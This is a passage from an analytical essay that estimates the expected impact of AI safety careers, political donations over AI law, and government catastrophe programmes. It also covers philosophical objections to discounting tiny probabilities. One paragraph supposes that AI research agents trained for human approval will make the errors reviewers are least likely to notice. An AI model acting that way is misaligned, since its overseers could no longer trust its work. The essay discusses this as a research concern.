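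Extra researchers, like extra dollars, usually achieve less as the field grows. Suppose one more person's effect is inversely proportional to the number already working. Wiblin's one in 17,000 then falls to about one in 730,000 with 1,100 people in the field instead of 25, and to one in 2 million with 3,000. Raising the estimated chance of superintelligence this century from 10% to 50% multiplies the last two chances by five, to one in 150,000 and one in 400,000.

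Some estimates miss this effect because they divide the field's total achievement by the number of researchers. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, does this for a pessimistic and a middle case. In the pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers together save 8.3 million years of life, so each saves about one person per year of work. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers together save 12.5 billion years of life, so each saves about one person per five minutes of work.

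Both figures are averages, but a newcomer needs to know how much one more person adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. If 500 had an 8% chance and 1,000 had a 10% chance (invented figures), the average across all 1,000 would be one in 10,000 each, but the second 500 would have added only two percentage points, or one in 25,000 each.

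### Short careers and replaceable researchers

Wiblin's team works for decades, but Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, assumes that his time in the field will end when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because by then people will either have solved the safety problem or failed. If he graduates in May 2029 and AGI arrives around 2033, he will have 3.6 years. Using figures on Norwegian academics, he assumes he will produce 30% of the average researcher's output for the first two years and 70% after that, so his 3.6 years equal 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

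The 2033 date comes from a forecast made in January 2023, which Hazem mistakenly dated to 2026. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, he would have about seven months and would contribute less than 0.2 of a researcher-year. Shorter timelines also reduce what everyone else can do, so an established researcher's share of the total changes less. A student's share falls more because training takes up so much of the remaining time.

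Replaceability reduces the figure again. Suppose a safety group has one vacancy, and the person it hires is 10% more productive than the runner-up, who goes into advertising instead. The field gains about a tenth of what the new employee produces. If the group would otherwise have left the post empty, the field gains all of it. The runner-up might also find another safety job and displace somebody else, who might do the same, until someone leaves the field or an employer creates a new post. Hazem guesses that 30% of his work would not have happened without him, and doubts that anyone could measure this.

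His evidence is that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers grows only 1.25-fold. He treats this as a sign that others won't fill the gap, but it could equally mean that someone else would willingly take nearly any junior post. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed according to the 2025 count. Senior researchers who can supervise them are much scarcer, as are experienced managers. The 30% is therefore probably too high for a typical graduate and too low for someone who can run a team.

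### Research by AI systems

A new researcher may also have to compete with AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and scoring the results on public tests. Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one chip. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

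Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 and probably benefited from some luck. The experiment still gives a graduate a reason to avoid a career spent improving scores on established tests, since AI agents can already do much of that work cheaply.

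Much of the field's work can't be measured with a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding whether a model's good behaviour in tests means it would behave well with real power. AI agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. People who can catch those mistakes could become more valuable as agents produce more research.

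AI agents could therefore raise or lower a newcomer's odds. If they multiply the field's output by ten and leave hers unchanged, her share of the total falls to about a tenth of what it was. If they help her as much as everyone else, her share stays the same. If they produce much more work that only a few people can judge, and she is one of those people, her share might rise.

### A range of estimates

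Hazem's model combines most of these considerations. It assumes that each doubling of all the research ever done removes a fixed fraction of the risk. When one person's output is small compared with the field's, the reduction is approximately

$$\text{risk reduction} = r \times f \times \frac{y}{Y \ln 2} \times s$$

where *r* is the baseline risk, *f* is the fraction removed by each doubling, *y* is the person's output, *Y* is the field's total output and *s* is the share of the person's work that nobody else would have done. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to a total of 15,000 is about one 6,100th of a doubling. With Hazem's 5% for *f*, 30% for *s* and a baseline of 0.75%, his career would lower the risk by one in 54 million.

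Hazem had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. One of its members told him that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and correcting this alone raises the result to one in 1.6 million. He added a warning that other numbers may also be wrong but left the rest of the article unchanged, and he now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The table applies his formula to three sets of inputs. The cautious baseline comes from the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and the middle one is the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. The larger field total allows for about four times as many researchers as the 2025 count found. The hopeful case assumes someone in the most productive fifth of researchers, who produce 2.5 times the average in the Norwegian data. The 1%, 10% and 70% figures for *f* and *s* are guesses,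 although one reader of an earlier estimate suggested 5–10% for each doubling.

| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (*r*) | 0.12% | 10% | 25% |
| Risk removed by each doubling of research (*f*) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Her output in average researcher-years (*y*) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 9 |
| The field's total researcher-years (*Y*) | 60,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share nobody else would have done (*s*) | 10% | 30% | 70% |
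| Reduction in risk | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 66,000 |
| Present lives saved in expectation | 0.4 | 2,000 | 126,000 |

The hopeful estimate is about 300,000 times the cautious one. The baseline accounts for a factor of 208, more than any other input, but surveys and forecasts provide at least some information about it. Nobody has measured how much risk a doubling of research removes. The reduction could be close to zero if current methods will be useless on much more capable systems, and that would lower the estimate in every column. The table also assumes that her work can't do harm.

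### Four introductions from a president

Thornley is optimistic because his readers are about four introductions away from the people who decide. This reasoning could apply to a safety researcher whose results persuade a company to delay a release, as well as to a citizen with a well-connected friend.

How often each person persuades the next matters more than the number of introductions. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of persuading the president. If persuading the president then has a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe, the person who started the chain has a one in a million chance of making the difference. If each introduction has a 1% chance of success instead, that chance falls to one in 10 billion. A researcher who already works for an AI company may need only two introductions, which would make success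 100 times more likely at 10% per introduction and 10,000 times more likely at 1%.

The last step in the chain could be the strongest. Daniel Kokotajlo has reportedly said that changing the chief executive of an AI company could shift his p(doom) by ten percentage points or more. But people who want AI development to go faster can also reach the same executives through a few introductions. If everyone had an equal share of influence over the outcome, each person's share would be about one in 8.3 billion. Influence doesn't divide this neatly, because several people can each be essential to one decision. Still, Thornley needs a reason to think his readers' share is much larger than average.

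One of those readers says from experience that policymakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet, and that a single conversation with one does more good than almost any other intervention. The first claim is easy to check. To support the second, people would have to record every approach to a decision-maker, including the ones that led nowhere, and find out what happened afterwards. Better still, a safety organisation could choose at random which legislators' offices to brief, then compare the votes of the legislators it briefed with the votes of those it didn't. For technical research, it would help to know how often AI companies adopt a published safety method, and whether they would soon have found it themselves.

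### Whether the work helps or harms

Thornley accepts that a researcher must subtract her chance of causing a catastrophe from her chance of averting one. In a comment on Hazem's article, Michael Dickens says its model's biggest omission is the possibility that safety research is harmful. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Work on today's models might also draw people away from the harder problem of making a superintelligence safe.

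Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to the same article, says that anyone who works on AI will have a large effect and that the hard part is making it a good one. He thinks even worthless research does harm, because it takes up other people's attention. Researchers who exaggerate their results also encourage false hope. Bowkis and colleagues describe how research could create false hope by accident. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests' errors are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. If the tests share a flaw, that chance might be as high as 1 in 10. Someone who adds a sixth test with the same flaw would make the model no safer, but could help persuade a company to release it.

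Small uncertainties about help and harm can leave the sign of a career's effect unknown. Suppose a researcher puts her chance of averting a catastrophe at between 1 and 5 in 10 million, and her chance of causing one at between 0.5 and 4 in 10 million. The difference lies between

$$1 - 4 = -3 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 - 0.5 = 4.5$$

in 10 million. Counting only present people, her career might cost 2,500 lives in expectation or save 3,700. If she takes the middle of each range, the net chance is 0.75 in 10 million in her favour, but a modest change to either range would reverse it.

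Rethink Priorities' model of a small AI safety project includes this risk. According to another comment on Hazem's article, the model's default settings give the project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. The project then has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of harming. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, it cancels about 43% of the expected benefit. If the harm would be more than 2.3 times as large, the project does more harm than good on average.

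People in the field disagree about which work is likely to backfire. One safety researcher has named only two areas that seem robustly good to him, theoretical work on how agents reason and attempts to understand what happens inside AI models. He is unsure whether tests for dangerous abilities and nearly all policy work do good or harm. Another researcher replied that any action could backfire, including a donation to a malaria charity, but that AI safety work in aggregate substantially reduces the expected risk. The second researcher also thought any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse.

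These two beliefs are compatible. If a project has a 90% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is 80% of what it would be if the project were certain to help. But a few very good projects could account for most of the field's benefit, and a newcomer can't assume that hers will be one of them. Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why earlier safety work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same. Such an explanation would at least give a newcomer a reason to prefer one project to another.

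Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, is sceptical for another reason. He considers it speculation to claim that AI work can only hasten disaster, and says that opposite stories are just as plausible. AI might bring about a utopia that we should reach as soon as possible, or safety research might delay disaster by decades. If these possibilities balanced, the expected effect of a safety career would be zero. But opposite stories aren't equally likely just because both can be told, and Cohen himself approves of researchers who develop AI with a strong focus on safety. He expects the methods that work on today's problems to work on the worst ones too, which Yudkowsky and Dickens doubt.

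### What the career costs

A safety researcher usually draws a salary, so the cost of her career is whatever good she would have done otherwise. Suppose that in another job she would give $50,000 a year to buy malaria nets. Over 3.6 years she would give $180,000, which would save 45 lives at $4,000 each. Counting only people now alive, the safety career does better if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than

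$$\frac{45}{8.3 \times 10^9} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one in 180 million. The middle estimate of one in 4 million passes easily, even though it is below Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold, and would still pass if harm cancelled 43% of the benefit. On the cautious estimate, her career would save less than half a life, and she should take the other job unless she gives a lot of weight to future generations.

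Over a longer career of forty years, the same donations would save 500 lives, so the safety career would need to lower the risk by at least one in 17 million to match them. She might also give up a higher salary or work she enjoys more. Even on the hopeful inputs, she would have a more than 99.99% chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

She doesn't have to commit to forty years at the start, though. After a year, she will have a better idea of whether other researchers use her results, how easily her employer could replace her and whether AI agents can do her job. Some safety work is also useful whether or not it prevents a catastrophe, since people who use AI today are better off if it deceives them less often. She will find it harder to estimate her chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and if none occurs, she may never know whether her work was part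 of the reason.

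## A donation to a political campaign over AI law

A donor who doubts that she can improve AI safety research might instead help elect someone who will write AI law. In October 2025 Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, announced that he was running for Congress. Some people gave to his campaign mainly because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that requires the companies building the most advanced AI to plan for catastrophic risks.

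### The race in New York's 12th District

Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) on the day Bores announced his campaign. He called donating one of the best opportunities he had seen for reducing existential risk from AI, and planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. The Manhattan district is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 primary would effectively decide the seat. Another donor, who wrote *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, gave the maximum after reading an essay on how cost-effective a donation would be.

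Super PACs, which can spend without limit on an election but can't coordinate with a candidate, then spent much larger sums. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm a16z, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, most of it from a network that Anthropic funds indirectly. Employees of AI companies gave his campaign another $450,000 directly. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put at least $10 million behind the favourite, Micah Lasher. Lasher won, leading by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted.

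### From dollars to votes

Neyman guessed that the campaign could gain one vote for every extra $300 it spent on advertising. He started with $100 per vote for an ordinary primary, a figure he took from watching campaigns and from experts' casual remarks. He tripled it because Bores's race would be well funded and television advertising in New York is expensive. A reply under his post includes a guess of $2,500 per vote for a close general election, where most people will vote for their usual party whatever ads they see.

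Researchers can measure the cost of a vote with an experiment in which a campaign sends leaflets to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compares the results there with those in the rest. This avoids two problems with simply comparing candidates' spending with their results. Donors like to back probable winners, which makes money look more effective than it is, and candidates in trouble also raise more, which makes it look less effective.

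Win rates have the same problem. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress in 2026 and 41 won, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many had safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve with a result by the next morning. Neither record shows how many votes the spending gained, because the groups chose which races to spend on.

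*Epistemic spot check*, an independent review of Neyman's model, replaces most of his single numbers with ranges. The reviewer spent 15 minutes looking for academic studies and concluded that $300 was about right, but used a range whose upper quartile was ten times the lower quartile. This input affected the answer more than any other. The reviewer thought another five to ten hours of work would allow a more confident estimate.

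The race suggests that $300 per vote was too low an estimate once super PACs were spending heavily. About 90,000 people voted in each of the district's previous three primaries. If turnout was similar in 2026, Bores received roughly 31,500 votes. At $300 each, the $19 million from friendly super PACs would have won twice that many. Most of that money must have won far fewer votes than Neyman's figure implies, or the other side's spending must have won many of them back.

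### From votes to a seat

Extra votes help only if the candidate would otherwise narrowly lose. Neyman's simplest model treats every winning margin between 0% and 30% as equally likely, so the chance of a margin below 1% is one in 30. In a race that close, he gave Bores a two in three chance of being one of the top two candidates and, if he was, an even chance of being the loser. Multiplying these gives a 1.1% chance that Bores would lose by less than 1%. A more detailed model raised this slightly, and Neyman settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

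An extra $300,000 would then gain Bores 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 per point. Neyman thought money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much, because a strong start attracts endorsements. After reducing the benefit by 10% because the donations might provoke opposing spending, he estimated a cost of $85,000 per point. The spot check gave a roughly 50% chance that the true cost per point was between $36,000 and $380,000.

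In April 2026 Neyman revised his estimate in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, up from 20%, and thought a close result was more likely. But outside groups were spending much more than he had expected, so each extra dollar mattered less. He estimated that $3,500 would win about five votes, down from the twelve implied by his earlier figures, and would raise the chance of victory by slightly over 0.01 percentage points, or about one in 10,000.

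At the turnout assumed above, Bores lost by about 3,600 votes, so no gift within the legal limit would have changed the result. The district's 2020 primary had a similar margin of just over 3,700 votes. One loss can't show that Neyman was wrong, since he thought a very narrow result was unlikely. But anyone could test his method on other elections. If he gave a 1.6% chance of a narrow loss in each of 500 races, about eight should end that way.

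### From a seat to a lower risk of catastrophe

Neyman reached the rest of his estimate by multiplying four guesses. He thought the risk of existential catastrophe would be five percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise than if they were generally unwise. He attributed 10% of the government's influence to Congress and supposed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result, because Bores might do as much good in other roles, such as a cabinet post:

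$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 \times 2 = 0.0002$$

On these figures, electing Bores would reduce the risk by one in 5,000.

Some evidence bears on the 2%. Leaders of the New York legislature decide which bills get a vote, and Neyman reports that Bores spent a lot of political capital to pass the RAISE Act while technology companies lobbied against it. One determined legislator can therefore matter. But the 2% has to measure the difference between Bores and whoever would hold the seat without him, and Lasher co-sponsored the same act. Neyman also thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety a priority. In November 2026 voters elected Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, so Bores would have been less unusual than Neyman supposed.

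*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats also won control of Congress. A Democratic member can now get further with a bill than when Neyman wrote, although the president can still veto it. Researchers could track which bills introduced by members like Wiener pass, but would find it harder to establish whether somebody else would have passed a similar bill anyway.

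By contrast, nobody can check the five points by comparing how often catastrophe follows wise and unwise government. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a tentative estimate from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than today and about 7% under a strong international agreement, though its author has since revised the difference downwards. That difference of 38 points is for action by the whole world, so it should be larger than Neyman's. Someone who accepts the sceptical forecasters' baseline of 0.12% can't believe that wise decisions would remove more than 0.12 points, which is less than a three-hundredth of the 38 points.

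### What one gift achieves

The table multiplies Neyman's figures for two gifts. He valued the second half of a $7,000 launch-day donation less than the first half, because the campaign couldn't spend the second half on the primary. The comparison with malaria nets uses the same $4,000 per life saved as the earlier cases.

| | $7,000 on launch day | $3,500 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gift wins Bores the seat | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 10,000 |
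| Reduction in risk if he wins | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reduction in risk from the gift | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Present lives saved in expectation | 1,200 | 170 |
| Lives saved by nets for the same money | 1.75 | 0.9 |

If these figures are right, the donor doesn't need to count future generations to justify the gift. Even in April, the gift would have matched nets if electing Bores reduced the risk by about one in 950,000, so Neyman's one in 5,000 could be 190 times too high and the gift would still do as much good as nets. Two plausible changes would together eliminate that margin. Replacing Neyman's five points with 0.12 makes the gift about 42 times less valuable. If Lasher would also do nine-tenths of what Bores would have done, the gift is worth ten times less again, and nets do more good.

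The launch-day estimate also looks suspiciously good. At $85,000 per percentage point, it implies that each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk costs $42,500. The lowest recent estimate for AI safety work in general was $1.2 million. An unusual opportunity could explain some of that gap, but Karnofsky's adjustment would move such an extreme figure towards the average, particularly since most of it is based on guesses.

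### Whether a visible success would make the bet less Pascalian

If Bores had won by three votes and a donor's $3,500 had brought him five, she would know that she had changed who sat in Congress. On Neyman's figures, her chance of having helped to avert a catastrophe would rise from one in 50 million to one in 5,000. The bet would no longer look Pascalian to someone who objects only to tiny probabilities. But someone who thinks the one in 5,000 is invented would still object, because a close election provides no evidence about how a member of Congress affects the risk.

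The launch-day gift had a one in 1,400 chance of changing the election, well above even Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, but its chance of averting a catastrophe was only one in 7 million, far below the threshold. A donor who uses Buffon's threshold can still give if she counts the election as the outcome, but then she needs a reason other than the catastrophe to care who wins. She might have one, since a law that makes companies report dangerous incidents could prevent smaller disasters. The version of the RAISE Act that Neyman described covered harms starting at a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

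She would learn more from later successes. If a member she had helped elect passed a law, and an AI company then delayed a dangerous model because of it, she would have observed most of the steps between her gift and a safer world. She would still have to guess how likely that model was to cause a catastrophe.

Charities that try to influence politicians face the same problem. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* evaluates a group that had only about three full-time policy advisers in Britain but persuaded 125 British parliamentarians in sixteen months to sign a statement recognising the risk of extinction from AI. Counting signatures is a good way to compare ControlAI with other campaigns, but a donor also needs evidence that the signatures will lead to laws and that the laws will reduce the risk.

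### Opposing money, backlash and weak laws

Donations to one side can prompt the other side to spend more. Neyman made only a small allowance for this because he thought there was already an 80% chance that the technology industry's super PAC would oppose Bores even if Bores raised very little, and that an extra $1 million would add only five percentage points. The spot check's author thought the allowance was too low but had no evidence for a better one. The $8 million is evidence against the belief that a large campaign fund will decide a race, but most of it probably doesn't count against a single gift, since Leading the Future was angry about Bores's law rather than his fundraising.

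The attacks may even have helped Bores. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, and the fight brought him favourable national coverage. Neyman thought the group mainly wanted to claim credit for a probable defeat to frighten other politicians. His contacts in Washington told him that members of Congress were already being advised to avoid AI safety. If Neyman was right, donors who made Bores more prominent without getting him elected may have made that warning more effective. The November results suggest that the effect didn't last, since ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, the largest pro-safety network, won.

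A gift can also keep the donor out of a government job, because political donations are public. Neyman guessed that a record of giving to Democrats had a 10% chance of denying a technical researcher a government post she would otherwise get. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will want one, and that having her in government would be worth 2% as much as electing Bores. The expected loss is then equivalent to lowering his chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points. The launch-day gift was worth 0.07 points but the April one only 0.01, so a researcher with no earlier donations on record would have done more harm than good by giving $3,500 in April.

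People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the laws. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes two policy analysts on the AI executive order President Trump signed in 2026. One called its 30-day review period a reasonable compromise, and the other thought the order was a mistake.

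One of Neyman's readers worried that Bores, who had praised a Californian safety law as a way to win the AI race, might make moderate regulation more likely at the expense of strong regulation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a moderate law would remove 1% of the risk and a strong one 20%, and that electing Bores would raise the chance of a moderate law by ten percentage points but lower the chance of a strong one by one point. On average, his election would then remove 0.1% of the risk and add back 0.2%. A donor who believed these figures shouldn't give to him, even if she were certain that her money would get him elected.

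## A billion-dollar programme and its individual donors

Governments can fund protection against AI as well as regulate it, and they can spend far more than any donor. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess whether the United States should fund a national programme against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They use the cost-benefit methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, so their case doesn't depend on the value of the far future.

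### What the programme would cost and save

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their main risk figures from Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is

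$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

A constant risk of about 1.85% per decade would add up to this total. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, arms-control measures, work on AI safety and policy, and a network that would search wastewater for new pathogens. Together these would cost about $320 billion over ten years, including $122 billion for the wastewater network and at most $10 billion for AI. Shulman and Thornley assume a cost of $400 billion to be safe.

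They claim that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. To make the figure plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This helps a reader see how modest the claim is, but doesn't provide evidence that the claim is true.

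US agencies put a price on safety by looking at what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, such as by buying smoke alarms or accepting lower wages for safer work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, and $7 million is about the bottom of its range.

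Shulman and Thornley start with the lower figure. On their assumptions, the programme saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. They treat the whole benefit as if it came at the end of the decade, and discount it by 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that federal guidance sets:

$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, which alone exceeds the programme's cost. The calculation excludes benefits to foreigners. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

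### Whether the government would be making a Pascalian bet

A one in 1,000 chance is ten times Buffon's threshold, the highest proposed cutoff for ignoring small probabilities. The government also doesn't need an enormous payoff to justify the programme, because it counts only present citizens and values their lives as it does when deciding whether to install a crash barrier. With these valuations, it wouldn't spend heavily on a remote chance. On the cautious figures, the programme pays for itself only if it lowers the risk by at least one in 1,600. A reduction of one in a million would be worth about $650 million, far less than the programme's $400 billion cost.

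The remaining objection is that the probability is made up. Shulman and Thornley have a good answer to this for pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument is based on a disaster that has already happened, so it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented one.

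They have no such check for AI, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. But the AI work is cheap by comparison. On the cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe this decade by at least one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $1 billion would lower the risk over a century by one in 100,000. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would lower it by one in 10,000. Spread evenly over ten decades, that reduction would be worth about $13 billion to Americans, including those not yet born, which is only slightly more than the work would cost. But Greaves and MacAskill assumed a baseline risk of 0.1%. If the baseline is 10%, as Ord estimates, and the work removes the same fraction of it, the benefit is a hundred times larger.

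So a society that funded the whole programme would be buying safety as societies ordinarily do, though with weaker evidence for the AI part than for the rest. This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a donor, because she has cheaper ways to save lives than a government usually considers. A 0.1-point reduction in risk would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, and a 0.5-point reduction would lower the price to $16,000. Both are bargains for an agency that pays $7 million per life, but malaria nets save a life for about $4,000.

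### Kosonen's asteroid defences

The programme costs about $1,200 per American and is worth almost $2,000 to each. But an American who sent the Treasury $1,200 on her own would pay for only one 330-millionth of the programme and lower the risk by about one in 330 billion. Shulman and Thornley call prevention a collective action problem because many people would gain from a safer world, but few gain personally from working for one. Altruism would solve the problem if people valued each other's lives enough, but it doesn't help if they also ignore tiny probabilities, as a case from Kosonen's thesis shows.

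An asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless somebody stops it. There are many defence stations. Each has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, and firing has a small cost, but if enough of them fire, one of them will probably succeed. Suppose there are 10 million stations, and each has an independent one in a million chance (these numbers are invented, and Kosonen admits that her case is unrealistic). If they all fire, the chance of saving the Earth is

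$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

Now suppose that every operator ignores probabilities below one in 100,000. Each disregards the possibility that her own shot will make the difference. In every other case, firing has a downside and no benefit, so she doesn't fire. All the others reason the same way, so the asteroid hits.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person does better by a theory's standards, but together they do worse by those same standards. Selfishness doesn't cause the dilemma here, since all the operators want to save the Earth and accept the same theory about how to decide.

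Ignoring improbable outcomes instead of improbable states doesn't help. In Kosonen's second version, there are many asteroids, each with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, although at least one probably will. Each station can stop only one asteroid. An operator who ignores the tiny chance that her asteroid will hit sees no point in firing, so again nobody fires.

Parfit considered ignoring small chances a common mistake in moral arithmetic. He imagined nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If each component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe each day, and many reactors have many such components, a catastrophe will soon happen. His example is convincing, but the engineers design all the components, while each of Kosonen's operators controls a single station.

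### Kosonen's dilemma for the discounter

Someone who ignores small probabilities could save the Earth by considering what all the operators can do together. Kosonen calls this principle Collective Difference-Making and describes two versions. In the first, you set your threshold for ignoring probabilities low enough that such disasters don't arise. In the second, you add up the chances from everyone's choices and ignore none of them if the total is above your threshold.

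On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10,000 gift to AI safety has a one in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, but $1 billion from many donors has a one in 100,000 chance. Kosonen concludes that people who discount tiny probabilities cannot rely on the No Difference Argument against giving. If they take other people's choices into account, they no longer have an objection to the gift. If they don't, their theory lets the asteroid hit, which makes it too implausible to support any objection.

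The first half of this argument depends on the threshold and on how much of the giving she counts. One in 100,000 is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so a follower of Buffon could ignore the whole $1 billion. If the baseline risk is 5% instead of 0.1%, the chance for $1 billion rises to one in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

For the second half, a discounter might answer that a real asteroid defence would have a commander. She would decide for all the stations at once, see a 99.995% chance of success, and order them to fire. The discounter could add that a theory can still be useful if it goes wrong only when nobody is in charge. This answer is weak for AI safety, where nobody is in charge of the donors. It also has the odd implication that a Treasury official who ignores small probabilities should approve a billion-dollar programme but refuse to give it $10,000 of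 their own money.

Counting other people's choices creates problems of its own. Kosonen imagines a great many planets, each with an asteroid heading for it and one station that has a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid. If the operators ignore each other, they all stand down and lose every planet, when they could probably have saved at least one. But if they count each other, whether we should defend the Earth depends on whether aliens in distant galaxies also face asteroids, although neither of us can affect the other. That seems absurd, and it would also be hard to know how many aliens there are. A discounter who counted everyone everywhere might never be able to ignore a small probability.

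### An individual controls only her own act

A more basic objection is that a consequentialist has no reason to care about the collective probability. She judges an act by the difference between what would happen if she did it and what would happen if she didn't. The chance that 10 million stations will stop the asteroid if they all fire isn't the result of any of her options, because she can't make millions of strangers fire theirs. If she has no influence over them, their choices are part of the circumstances in which she acts.

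In the asteroid case, adding up the chances even gets the importance of her shot backwards, because Collective Difference-Making implies that she should fire when there are millions of other stations but not when hers is the only one. If she alone fires, she has a one in a million chance of saving the Earth. If all the others fire too, somebody else will almost certainly hit the asteroid, and the chance that her shot makes the difference falls to one in 22 billion.

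Kosonen mentions several defences of the principle, including rule consequentialism, the view that you should follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them. "Fire at the asteroid" is such a rule, and "reduce existential risk" may be another. But an individual donor can't choose which rules other people accept. If she follows a rule that would work well in a world of like-minded people, she may do less good in this one, and a person who cares about results has to explain why she should follow it anyway. Rule consequentialism also doesn't clearly favour a gift to AI safety. If everyone gave $10,000 to it, the field would have trillions of dollars it couldn't use, so a good rule would have to include a stopping point, and a donor would again have to estimate what the next gift achieves.

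Evidential decision theory provides a different defence. Under this theory, you should choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, given everything the choice indicates about the world. If the other operators think much as you do, your decision to fire is evidence that they will fire too, so given that you fire, the asteroid probably misses. Under causal decision theory, its main rival, only the effects of your own act count.

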